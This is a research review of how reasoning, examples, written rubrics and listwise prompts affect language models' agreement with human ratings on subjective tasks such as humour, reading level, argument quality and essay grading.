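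The table's results for native and prompted reasoning come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the type of reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash was tested with both. Without examples, its average rho was 0.58 with direct scoring, 0.68 with the two-pass method and 0.73 with native reasoning. If its native reasoning was off during the two-pass test, prompting alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. For Qwen3.5-9B on the Slovene textbooks, however, the two-pass method lowered rho from 0.755 to 0.681, while native reasoning raised it to 0.876.

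Examples partly substituted for reasoning, since the first example for each level raised rho by 0.080 with direct scoring but by only 0.016 with native reasoning. Across all methods, average rho rose from 0.603 without examples to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.634 with three. Further examples kept increasing the share of texts placed at exactly the right level, so they helped the models use the scale even when they no longer improved the ranking. On Newsela, where the texts are long, rho fell with every added example. The longer prompts may partly explain this, because some left no room for the whole text being judged.

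Defining the levels also helped. When Thieffry and Martinc removed only the definitions from the direct prompt, average rho fell for all four models, including from 0.598 to 0.465 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.537 to 0.524 for phi-4. Qwen's drop was almost as large as the average difference native reasoning made across the two reasoning models.

Many of the smaller differences may be noise. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B with native reasoning twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and a different limit on prompt length. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, but 11.3% of the predicted levels still differed between the runs and rho changed by 0.049. With one example per level, 23.1% differed and rho changed by 0.122. Tiny numerical differences can probably grow over hundreds of words of reasoning. The researchers advise against treating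 smaller differences between settings as real effects, and this applies to all the gains from prompted reasoning in the table. The average gain from native reasoning is more reliable because it combines many runs and appears in every collection. Variation between runs also makes Qwen 3.6 Plus's losses on the creativity task less certain, since a standard error based on the number of pictures does not include it.

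Features of a text probably also indicate its reading level more reliably than its funniness. Newsela's editors produced the reading levels by rewriting each article, often by shortening sentences. Average sentence length alone has a rho of about 0.95 with these levels, higher than any of the models achieved. A model can find features like this by examining the text step by step.

### Choosing the better of two answers

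Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested native reasoning in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which one of each pair is known to be better. They showed the models every pair in both orders. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, by an average of 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. Adding seven examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

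The gain varied widely between subsets. On the subset called Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 77.1% to 96.1%. On difficult chat questions it improved from 60.1% to 78.8%, and on ordinary chat questions only from 95.1% to 96.1%. It had hardly any room to improve on ordinary chat, so the small gain there is weak evidence that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics. The smallest model started at 64.0% on the same chat questions and reached 83.0% with reasoning. Reasoning can therefore help a weak judge with ordinary conversation, at least when one answer is clearly better.

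On safety questions, a written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's advantage to its detailed policy on when a chatbot should refuse a request. A model that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by thinking longer, which fits the method view that a useful prompt has to supply what the model lacks.

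Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether reasoning makes judges more consistent. They had thirteen models compare every pair of answers, in both orders, for 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. They counted how often a verdict failed to reverse when they swapped the answers. Their usual prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a second version asked for the verdict alone.

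Without explanations, ten of the thirteen models became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, some of them only slightly. DeepSeek-V3's rate of inconsistent pairs fell from 46.7% to 34.9%, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 41.3% to 64.9%. Feng and colleagues say that weaker models need the explanation and the best ones can do without it. But GPT-4o mini, one of the least consistent models on the hard set, also became more consistent without explanations. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are built to reason before answering whatever the prompt says, so the second version removed only their visible explanation.

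A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Across the thirteen models, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on questions with known answers, but this doesn't show that using a prompt to make one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

The researchers also had a model write a list of criteria once for each question and use the same list for every pair, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. They think judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, a model that reasons afresh about each pair of jokes may apply a new standard each time, and settling the criteria first may help more.

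### How a written score loses information

The most developed explanation of why reasoning can make a model's judgments worse is about how the model produces a score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score on the scale. Researchers who can see these probabilities can use all of them instead of only the score the model writes.

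Suppose a direct prompt asks a model to score joke A (about the gym fees) and joke C (about the self-help book) from 1 to 5, and the model assigns the scores these probabilities.

| Joke | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The most likely score is 3 for both jokes, so the printed scores tie. The means show that the model slightly prefers joke A.

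Now suppose the model reasons first. It writes that joke A has a familiar subject and a mild surprise and is about average. Almost any score except 3 would contradict that text, so the probability of 3 rises close to 1. The same happens with joke C. Both means are now about 3.0, so the preference has disappeared. Different reasoning might have led to a 4 for joke A, but the researcher sees only the reasoning the model happened to write.

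In symbols, let *x* be the joke, *r* the reasoning and *s* the score. Over all the reasoning that the model could write,

P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(s | x, r),

where the sum runs over every possible *r*. A single run picks one *r* and shows only P(s | x, r). The variance of the score splits in a similar way:

Var(s | x) = E[Var(s | x, r)] + Var(E[s | x, r]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the model has written its reasoning, and CoT makes it small. The second is how much the score varies with the reasoning the model happens to write, which a single run cannot show. If the model's reasoning led to each score as often as the table suggests, scoring each joke once would put A ahead of C 56% of the time, tie them 33% and put C ahead 11%.

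*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this collapse on RewardBench and MT-Bench, another set of chatbot answers with human preferences. With scores rescaled to 0 to 1, GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without CoT and 0.039 with it. Across four models, judges that used the mean of the distribution as their score did better without CoT in 30 of 40 comparisons.

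The effect of CoT on accuracy depends on whether the researcher uses the mean of the model's score distribution or the most likely score. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored answers one at a time, removing CoT raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score. For GPT-4o, removing CoT raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0% with the mean and lowered it from 85.1% to 84.0% with the most likely score. A researcher who uses only the most likely score therefore loses little accuracy by using CoT, because that score already leaves out most of the graded information in the distribution.

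Ties account for much of the difference. Even without CoT, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%, although the scale had nine points. In about 70% of these ties, the mean score was higher for the better answer. After CoT, the mean scores were close to the most likely scores, so they separated fewer pairs. Asking for scores from 1 to 99 reduced Llama's ties to 24% but slightly increased GPT-4o's, perhaps because models produce some numbers more often than others.

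CoT had a different effect when the models chose between two answers. GPT-4o did better without it on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench, but the three smaller models did better with it on both. Removing CoT cut the MT-Bench accuracy of Prometheus 2, a small model trained as a judge, from 75.4% to 33.4%. Small models seem to need the written steps to compare two texts at all, and this benefit outweighs the lost information. The researchers tried only one CoT prompt for each format and tested no models with native reasoning. Their results for small models agree with the gains Jayarao and colleagues found when small models chose between answers.

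How scores are read also matters for the other experiments. Orwig and Beaty used printed numbers in both conditions, so reasoning had little graded information left to remove. The collapse therefore can't easily explain Qwen's losses on the creativity task. Thieffry and Martinc also used only the most likely level, because reasoning leaves almost no spread to average. This kept their comparison consistent but may have understated direct scoring, and a probability-weighted mean might have closed part of the 0.136 gap.

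### Attempts to recover the lost information

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to use training to remove the disadvantage of reasoning. They ranked documents by relevance to a search query, a task that is less subjective than ranking jokes but uses the same kind of pointwise score. The model answered "True" or "False" to whether each document was relevant, and the researchers ranked the documents by the probabilities of the two answers. Before any special training, direct scoring gave a better ranking than CoT in 14 of 18 comparisons. After training on hundreds of thousands of examples, direct scoring was still better. On one standard test, the largest Qwen3 model scored an nDCG@10 of 73.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) with direct scoring and 70.1 with CoT.

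The researchers then tried three fixes. They rewarded the reasoning model for correct answers, taught it to give relevance grades from 0 to 4 as well, and passed its reasoning to a separately trained scorer. Each fix improved most results, but direct scoring stayed ahead when it had the same grades to learn from. The rewards made the reasoning model about as accurate as the direct one at deciding whether a document was relevant, yet its rankings were still worse by 0.3 to 3.7 points. A model can correctly classify two documents as relevant without preserving the difference between them, which it needs to rank them.

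In a further test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to give its answer, then its reasoning, then the same answer again. Rankings based on the first answer scored 72.7, and those based on the second scored 68.2. They conclude that the reasoning weakened the signal. But the second answer came after the first, so the model could have copied it. Copying would push the second answer's probability close to 1 regardless of the reasoning. A version with unrelated text between the two answers would help separate these explanations.

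They argue more generally that reasoning written in words can't carry more information about relevance than the internal state that produced it. This is true of the words alone, but the model can still read the document when it gives its final answer, so it doesn't have to lose any information. Their experiments suggest that in practice it relies heavily on the conclusion it has just written. The researchers don't rule out that a different design could narrow the gap.

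Another possible fix is to run the reasoning several times and average the scores. In the example of jokes A and C, ten runs for each would put A ahead about 97% of the time. But two direct prompts would show the same preference as those twenty runs, provided the researcher can read the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* did not test this method.

Researchers sometimes want to predict how much people disagree, for example about a joke. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 setups on three such tasks. Native reasoning made the predictions worse, as expected if it pushes a model towards a single answer. But ordinary CoT prompting improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback. This is the reverse of what Thieffry and Martinc found for reading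 levels. The collapse of the score distribution cannot fully explain it, because prompted reasoning should then have made the predictions worse too.

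## Whether examples and guidelines convey the raters' standard

If a prompt includes a few rated jokes, a model could learn from the ratings how much of the scale readers use, for instance that they do give 1s and 5s. It could also learn what a level means, such as that a 3 is a joke most people smile at, and what the readers' taste is, perhaps that they like puns less than the model would otherwise predict. Guidelines can give the same information in words, although taste is hard to describe.

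A better grasp of the scale doesn't necessarily improve a ranking. Suppose a teacher gives three essays grades of 1, 3 and 5, and a model gives them 2, 3 and 4. The order is already perfect, so Spearman's rho is 1, but only one grade in three matches. Researchers who study essay grading often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) instead:

QWK = 1 − Σ(h − m)² / E.

Here *h* and *m* are the human and model grades for the same essay, and *E* is the average sum of squared differences if the same grades were paired at random. For the three essays, the squared differences add up to 2 and *E* is 10, so QWK is 0.8. Examples that taught the model to use the whole scale would raise QWK to 1 and leave rho unchanged. Adding more examples had a similar effect on reading levels in Thieffry and Martinc's tests. A gain in QWK is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the raters' taste than a gain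 in rho is.

### Three examples for each debate

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared prompts on 12 models that anyone can download, using 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. For each of 13,952 pairs, a crowdworker had chosen the better argument or called a tie, judging separately for logic, rhetoric (how persuasive an argument is) and dialectic quality (how much it helps to resolve the disagreement). The models answered the same questions with "A", "B" or "Tie", and the researchers took the majority answer from three runs. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these answers into rankings, which they compared with the human rankings.

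The plain prompt contains only the question of which argument is logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger. The few-shot prompt adds three example pairs of arguments on the same topic: one in which A is much better, one in which B is much better and one close tie.

Ocampo and colleagues call their third prompt chain-of-thought. It lists criteria, such as whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and includes the phrase "Let's think step by step". But the prompt limits the reply to a label, and the software allows no other output. None of the models has native reasoning either, so this prompt tests written criteria rather than reasoning. The table gives each model's rho with the human ranking, averaged over the three qualities.

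| Size | Model | Plain prompt | Three examples | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mistral 7B | 0.232 | 0.082 | 0.213 |
| Small | Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.056 |
| Small | Olmo2 7B | −0.032 | −0.103 | −0.003 |
| Small | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.201 |
| Small | Command-R 7B | 0.363 | 0.302 | 0.344 |
| Medium | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.172 | 0.246 | 0.084 |
| Medium | Mistral 22B | −0.094 | −0.053 | −0.084 |
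| Medium | Olmo2 32B | 0.377 | 0.295 | 0.380 |
| Medium | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.227 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
| Large | Llama 70B | 0.441 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| Large | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.466 | 0.459 | 0.443 |
| Large | Command-R 104B | 0.362 | 0.381 | 0.357 |

Ocampo and colleagues conclude that examples generally hurt the small and medium models and helped two of the three large ones. The correlations support this for the small models, four of which got worse. But three of the four medium models improved, although Mistral 22B's correlation stayed below zero. Across all sizes, six models did better with examples and six did worse. Llama 70B's gain of 0.036 was statistically significant. The written criteria helped only four models, none by more than 0.03, and eliminated most of Llama 8B's correlation.

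The models' choice of labels explains some of the losses. On logic, Mistral 7B called 81% of the pairs ties with the plain prompt, while the crowdworkers called 14% ties. With three examples, one of them a tie, it called only 1% of the pairs ties and chose argument B 95% of the time. On rhetoric, the examples made it choose argument A 85% of the time. Mistral's average agreement with the crowdworkers rose from 27% to 39%, but its rho fell from 0.232 to 0.082. A model that stops calling ties will agree with people more often by chance, because people seldom call them. But if it nearly always picks the argument in the same position, its choices contain almost no information about which arguments are better. Llama 8B and Olmo2 7B also agreed with people more often but ranked the arguments less accurately. The examples changed how often these models used each label but didn't teach them which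 arguments people prefer.

The experiment is a weak test of whether examples can teach a model the raters' standard. The researchers deliberately chose clear-cut pairs, and most models could probably already rank the best argument on a topic above the worst. An example is more informative when the raters' verdict differs from the one the model would have given. The examples also came from the test data, so the prompt included people's rankings of a few test arguments, which should have made few-shot prompting look slightly better than it was.

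Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the amount of noise in the human ranking is also unknown. Even Llama 70B with examples agreed with the crowdworkers on 52.9% of the pairs, compared with 46.9% for always answering "A".

### Examples on top of definitions

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested examples on a task closer to ranking jokes. They collected 200 short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence long, about hope, despair, longing, love or friendship. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five graduate students, all native speakers, rated each text from 1 to 3 on originality, fluency, elaboration, emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity.

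The zero-shot prompt already defined every rating level. For originality, a 1 meant a recognisable cliché and a 3 meant an unexpected combination of words with no cliché. The experiment therefore measured what examples add to guidelines. Modarres and colleagues tried three sets of examples: the highest-rated texts, the lowest-rated texts, and a mixture of high-, medium- and low-rated texts.

In pilot runs, examples generally lowered the models' correlation with the human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best with them, so the researchers used it for the main test. The mixed set of examples worked best there, but even with it, GPT-4.1's scores stayed largely the same as without examples, and in several cases they agreed less with the human ratings. With the mixed set, its correlation with the human ratings (rho) ranged from 0.18 for attractiveness, which was not statistically significant, to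 0.50 for elaboration. The lack of improvement is more convincing because choosing the best model and the best set favoured the examples.

The mixed set could show the model the whole scale, but rho does not measure that benefit. The level definitions may also have already covered most of what the examples could show. The rest was the students' taste, which a few examples apparently did not convey.

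Rater disagreement doesn't fully explain where the models failed. The averaged human ratings were about equally reliable for originality (0.395, where 1 is perfect) and attractiveness (0.399), but without examples, the seven models tested averaged a rho of about 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. The definitions may account for some of this gap. To judge originality, a model can look for clichés, but the top level of attractiveness requires a text to feel "purposeful and pleasing", which a model can't apply without already knowing what these readers find pleasing.

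A written definition may also misdescribe what raters do. The prompt defined elaboration as specific, sensory or concrete detail. Yet a count of the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", correlated with the human elaboration ratings (rho = 0.67). On the human-written texts, this count did significantly better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best zero-shot judge overall. The students may have rewarded length itself, which isn't part of the definition. But longer texts also have more room for detail, so the count may simply reflect how detailed they are.

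Small changes in wording had large effects in this study. When the researchers paraphrased the question about fluency, Claude's new scores correlated only weakly with its old ones (rho = 0.33). A modest effect from adding examples would therefore be hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

### The best, average and worst essays

Examples did more for essay grading. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) used 101 school-leaving exams, each containing two texts. Austrian grades run from 1, the best, to 5. A national rubric describes grades 1 to 4 for content, structure, style and language, and the researchers gave the models its criteria in every condition. They first tried four models, but three often failed to produce usable answers or used too little of the scale (Mixtral gave almost every text a 3),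 so they ran the remaining experiments on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

With the rubric alone, Llama's final grades had a QWK of 0.29, and it never gave a 1, the top grade. The researchers then had it grade sample texts, showing it the correct grade after each one, before it graded a student's exam. Practising on one excellent, one average and one failed text raised QWK to 0.40. The largest gains were on the longer of the two texts, where QWK rose from 0.09 to 0.49 for structure and from 0.19 to 0.44 for style. Llama also began to use the full range of grades. It seems to have needed an example of an excellent text, as well as the rubric's description of one, to give the top grade.

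More examples did not always help. Five examples, one for each grade, gave a QWK of 0.25. Llama graded too harshly when these ran from best to worst and too generously when they ran from worst to best, so the most recent examples seem to have influenced its grades more. Three examples for the longer text and five for the shorter one gave 0.43.

This is good evidence that examples can convey the range of a scale, but not that they convey a grader's taste. Kubesch and colleagues also tried putting the best, average and worst texts in the prompt with their grades, without any practice. This gave a higher QWK for the final grade (0.46), although Llama used fewer of the grades. Methods of this kind also generally had higher Pearson correlations with the human grades, except for style. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so using more of the scale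 does not in itself raise it. The practice that widened Llama's range so did not generally make its grades follow the human ones more closely.

The researchers also added a CoT instruction to the three-sample practice. Exact matches on the final grade rose from 25.7% to 32.8%, but QWK fell from 0.40 to 0.23, which suggests that the remaining errors were larger. But the two runs may not have covered the same exams. The percentages for the CoT run all match whole numbers of exams out of 58, while those for the original three-sample run match whole numbers out of 101. The five-sample run seems to have covered 80.

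If the three-sample run included all 101 exams, Llama probably graded the sample texts whose grades were in its prompt. There were few of these, but texts with extreme grades have a large influence on QWK, so the sample texts may account for some of the gain. Only one teacher had graded each exam, and the researchers ran most methods only once.

### Rules for judging a word's meaning

The clearest success for written guidelines comes from SemEval-2026 Task 5, part of an annual competition in language processing. Competing systems read a very short story containing an ambiguous word and rated from 1 to 5 how plausible one proposed meaning of the word was. Each reference rating is an average from at least five people. In one story, John tells his girlfriend he will give her a ring and is then excited to buy the jewellery. The meaning "a characteristic sound" for "ring" has a reference rating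 of 1.

Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, wrote two prompts. The first contained five examples, one for each rating, all of which the human raters had scored unanimously. The second replaced the examples with instructions to consider the story's opening, the ambiguous sentence and the ending separately. It also gave rules for turning the evidence into a number:

- If the ending clearly contradicts the meaning, the rating must be 1 or 2.
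- If the evidence is mixed or unclear, the model should choose the lower plausible rating.
- A rating of 5 requires explicit confirmation in the ending and no contradiction elsewhere.

On the test stories, the second prompt raised the rho of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 0.635 to 0.717. The older GPT-4o reached 0.731 with the same rules, which put the team in ninth place. The best model the team trained on human ratings reached only 0.527, but it was small and so a weak competitor. The rules also work only if the model can apply them, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached only 0.134 with the second prompt.

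The result doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement, because the second prompt also removed the examples and told the model to be impartial. In *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o their own scoring rubric without examples, and its rho on the test stories was 0.741. Wu and colleagues' rules may therefore have added little that an ordinary rubric would not.

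Sumanathilaka and colleagues then added rated stories similar to the one in question, drawn equally from stories whose proposed meaning people agreed was plausible, stories whose proposed meaning they agreed was implausible, and stories on which they disagreed. The table shows the effect on rho.

| Model | Stories | No examples | 3 examples | 9 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Development | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
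| GPT-4o | Test | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Development | 0.676 | 0.674 | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Test | 0.642 | 0.641 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Development | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.682 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Test | 0.674 | 0.706 | 0.531 |

The researchers describe the gains as consistent though modest, but GPT-4o did worse with examples on the development stories. Gemini did best with nine examples on the development stories, but its rho fell sharply with nine on the test stories. Examples chosen for their similarity to the test item therefore had no reliable effect once the prompt contained a rubric.

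Wu and colleagues also describe an error that a rule in their prompt should have prevented. In a story set in a library, a model gave the highest rating to "postponed" as the meaning of "shelved", while people gave it 1.4. The researchers link the error to the rule, which gives priority to the story's ending. But by their own account the ending also pointed to putting something on a shelf, so a model that followed the rule would have answered 1 or 2.

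### Whether stated criteria explain the pattern

One possible explanation for these results is that guidelines and examples work when people can put the raters' criteria into words. Word meanings fit this explanation because people can write a rule for endings that contradict a meaning. Reading levels also fit, since removing the level definitions made every model worse in Thieffry and Martinc's tests.

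Written guidelines also seem to fall short for humour. Before settling on pairwise comparisons, *HumorRank* used models to give about 41,000 numerical scores to jokes about headlines. It tried a scale from 0 to 100, a scale from 1 to 20 and a total of four separate ratings, and concluded that all three failed despite careful rubrics. But the pairwise method also used a structured prompt, so the problem may have been the scoring format more than the written criteria.

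Examples may add only a little even when researchers can define what they are looking for. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) had models detect psychological concepts in texts, such as gratitude and negative beliefs about oneself. Examples selected by testing raised F1 by an average of 0.03. CoT prompting slightly lowered F1 on average, but in the best case it raised Llama 3.3's score for negative beliefs from 0.51 to 0.60.

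Two results don't fit this explanation. Argument quality has detailed written criteria, yet adding them to the prompt lowered rho for eight of Ocampo and colleagues' twelve models. The criteria come from argumentation theory, and the crowdworkers may have judged by something else. The models also had to weigh as many as five criteria without writing out any reasoning. The other exception is the essay study, where Llama had detailed criteria but still graded poorly until it was given examples.

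A better explanation is that an addition helps when it supplies something the prompt lacks and the model can't guess. The sample essays showed Llama what a 1 and a 5 looked like. In the Persian study, the prompt already defined the levels, and the examples brought no measurable improvement. This fits the method view, but mainly for how models use the scale. There is much less evidence that a prompt can change a model's taste, which is difficult according to the prior view.

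The way researchers choose examples partly explains the lack of evidence. Ocampo and colleagues used the most lopsided pairs, Wu and colleagues used unanimous ratings, and Kubesch and colleagues used the best and worst essays. Clear examples are less likely to confuse a model, but the model probably already agrees with the raters on them. A better test of taste would use items on which the raters agree with one another but the model disagrees with them, and then measure how it ranks new items. In the closest result so far, from Chochlakis and colleagues, models partly picked up how one rater used the label "authority", but that usage can be stated as a one-sentence rule.

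It would also help to test reasoning, examples with guidelines, and joint reranking on the same subjective items, which no published study seems to have done. Modarres and colleagues came closest. They used examples and level definitions, had three models debate their scores and give reasons, and had models compare each text with a random one on the same topic. The debate brought no clear improvement, and the comparisons were less reliable overall than separate scores. But the models gave their reasons as part of a debate, and they compared two texts at a time rather than ordering a shortlist. Kohita and Yoshioka had models choose from shortlists of manga panels, but gave them no examples and did not ask for reasoning.

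## Whether showing the model all candidates together helps

An LLM judge that scores five jokes in five separate prompts has to apply the same standard each time without seeing its earlier scores. A listwise prompt has the model rank all five together, so it doesn't have to keep its standard consistent across prompts. The model can also compare similar jokes directly. If two are about gyms, for example, it can judge which one makes better use of the idea.

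But people often rate one item at a time, as the manga raters did, so comparing a joke with its neighbours may move the model's judgment away from theirs. The model may also overlook some candidates when a prompt contains hundreds. Candidates on a shortlist may be nearly identical, and their order in the prompt can change the result.

The few direct comparisons so far have had mixed results. In Ji and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's rankings correlated better with human rankings when it saw all the answers together, but it picked the answer people ranked highest less often. In Modarres and colleagues' Persian study, comparing texts in pairs was less reliable than scoring them separately.

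### Order effects and two early remedies

The order in which candidates are listed can strongly affect a model's ranking. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026), software predicted from purchase histories what shoppers would buy next. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then reordered the top 30 products, which the prompt listed in the software's order. The electronics data contained catalogue codes instead of product titles, so the model had nothing to judge the products by. It returned the list almost unchanged, with a Kendall's tau of 1.000 between the two orders.

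When the model could read titles, tau was still 0.88 for beauty products and 0.85 for movies. Some of this agreement may reflect good judgment, since the software's order was informative. But the electronics result shows that a model with no basis for a choice can follow the order in the prompt. If a model can't tell which of 30 jokes are funnier, its ranking may mostly repeat the order in which the researcher listed them.

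Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy, permutation self-consistency, in *Found in the Middle*. The researcher shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and finds the ranking that disagrees least with the model's rankings overall. If d(σ, σᵢ) is the number of pairs ordered differently in σ and the model's i-th ranking, σᵢ, the final ranking is the σ with the smallest Σ d(σ, σᵢ). Suppose the model ranks three shuffles of jokes A, B and C as B A C, A B C and A C B. The order A B C reverses one pair in the first ranking, none in the second and one in the third, a total of two. Every other order has a higher total, so A B C is the final ranking.

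The method raised scores by up to 18% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Llama 2 70B on sorting tasks and on ranking passages by relevance. Much stronger models have since replaced both. Shuffling cancels errors that depend on position but not other biases, such as a tendency to rank puns low. For jokes, the method should therefore make rankings steadier without necessarily bringing them closer to readers' rankings. It also needs one prompt per shuffle, which offsets some of the computation that a listwise prompt saves.

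In *RankPrompt*, Hu, Ge and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to compare several candidate answers step by step and gave it sample comparisons that a model had written. This improved the results of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on arithmetic and common-sense problems by up to 13%. On open-ended requests, the method's choices matched human preferences 74% of the time. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem usually diverge at a particular step that the model can check, but two jokes rarely do. *RankPrompt* also combined reasoning, examples and joint comparison, so we can't tell which of the three helped.

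### Choosing one manga panel from many

Kohita and Yoshioka tested listwise choice on humour in four experiments. They scored each method by the average share of raters who had found its chosen panel funny. In the first, a model read all 400 panels in one prompt and chose the funniest reply to each of the 250 posts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.325, compared with 0.320 for choosing the panel whose text was closest in meaning to the post and 0.255 for choosing at random. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two scores (±0.014 and ±0.022) overlap almost completely. Without written descriptions of the pictures, GPT-5's score fell to 0.314. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.261 with the descriptions, hardly better than chance.

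GPT-5 and the similarity method reached nearly the same average, but GPT-5 picked very funny panels more often, while the similarity method more often picked moderately funny ones. For a post about a ten-year-old pudding, the similarity method made a superficial link between "fridge" and "cool", while GPT-5 chose a panel with the words "THIS IS POISON."

In the second experiment, models reranked a shortlist from the similarity method, seeing all the candidates together. GPT-5 scored about 0.31 at every shortlist length, slightly below the 0.320 for taking the closest panel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS did no better, and their scores dropped once the shortlist had 256 panels or more. But the shortlists contained better choices. Always picking the panel with the most "funny" votes would have scored 0.48 with four candidates and 0.55 with eight, although luck in the five votes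 inflates both figures.

Kohita and Yoshioka then made the choice easier. In each new set, one panel had "funny" votes from at least four of the five raters, half of the panels had at most one such vote, and the rest fell in between. GPT-5 scored 0.46 with four candidates, 0.41 with eight and 0.37 with twelve. Crowdworkers who faced the same choice scored about as well. The researchers conclude that models can approach human performance when the funny option clearly stands out.

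The sets were funnier, so these higher scores don't necessarily reflect better judgment. Every set contained a favourite, whereas favourites are rare among the full 400 panels. If the votes follow the pattern implied by the study's overall averages, random choice would score about 0.38 on sets of four, 0.34 on sets of eight and 0.32 on sets of twelve. GPT-5 would then have beaten chance by 0.05 to 0.08, much like its lead of 0.07 in the first experiment. A model that always found the favourite would have scored at least 0.8.

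In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the other panels with ones that were more or less similar to the funny one.

| Candidates | Model | Low similarity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.437 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.467 | 0.468 | 0.444 |
| 4 | GPT-OSS | 0.457 | 0.456 | 0.385 |
| 8 | GPT-5 | 0.396 | 0.416 | 0.379 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
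| 8 | GPT-OSS | 0.402 | 0.386 | 0.348 |
| 12 | GPT-5 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.356 |
| 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 |
| 12 | GPT-OSS | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.341 |

Every model did worse with highly similar candidates than with dissimilar ones, and GPT-OSS, which the researchers describe as less powerful, lost the most. The researchers suggest that near-identical candidates also explain why reranking the shortlist failed, which may be partly true for GPT-OSS. Similarity seems to explain little of GPT-5's failure, because high similarity lowered its score by at most 0.020 and medium similarity didn't lower it at all, while its score on four-panel shortlists was about 0.17 below the best possible one.

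None of the four experiments had a model score the panels one at a time, so the study doesn't measure what showing them together adds. It does show that a listwise prompt to a strong 2025 model did no better than a similarity measure that takes much less compute.

### Scores, pairs and ties in judging jokes

The three scoring scales that the *HumorRank* researchers abandoned in favour of pairwise comparison failed in different ways.

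| Scale | Number of scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 17,317 | Jokes on the same headline spanned 20.6 points on average |
| Four ratings from 1 to 5, combined into a total out of 100 | About 12,000 | 88.5% of totals were exactly 70 |
| 1 to 20 | About 12,000 | 82.7% of scores were between 13 and 16 |

The combined ratings could not rank the jokes on 30.8% of the headlines, because every joke received the same total. The case against the 0 to 100 scale is weaker, since scores that span 20 points can still put jokes in order. The researchers rejected that scale partly because Llama 3.3 70B gave top marks to some rambling jokes and low marks to shorter ones on a headline about body wipes, but they relied on their own judgment of the jokes. They did not compare any of these scores with human ratings. They also used only the printed scores, although the model's probabilities for the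 possible scores might have broken some ties.

Pairwise comparison forces the judge to distinguish between jokes, but the first four models the researchers tried as judges seemed to favour their own jokes. Each model compared pairs of jokes written for five headlines by nine models, including itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 35 of the 40 comparisons that included one (87.5%). GPT-OSS 120B did so about 75% of the time, and Qwen3 32B 57.5%. All four agreed on the winner in only 79 of 180 comparisons, and the researchers rejected all four as judges.

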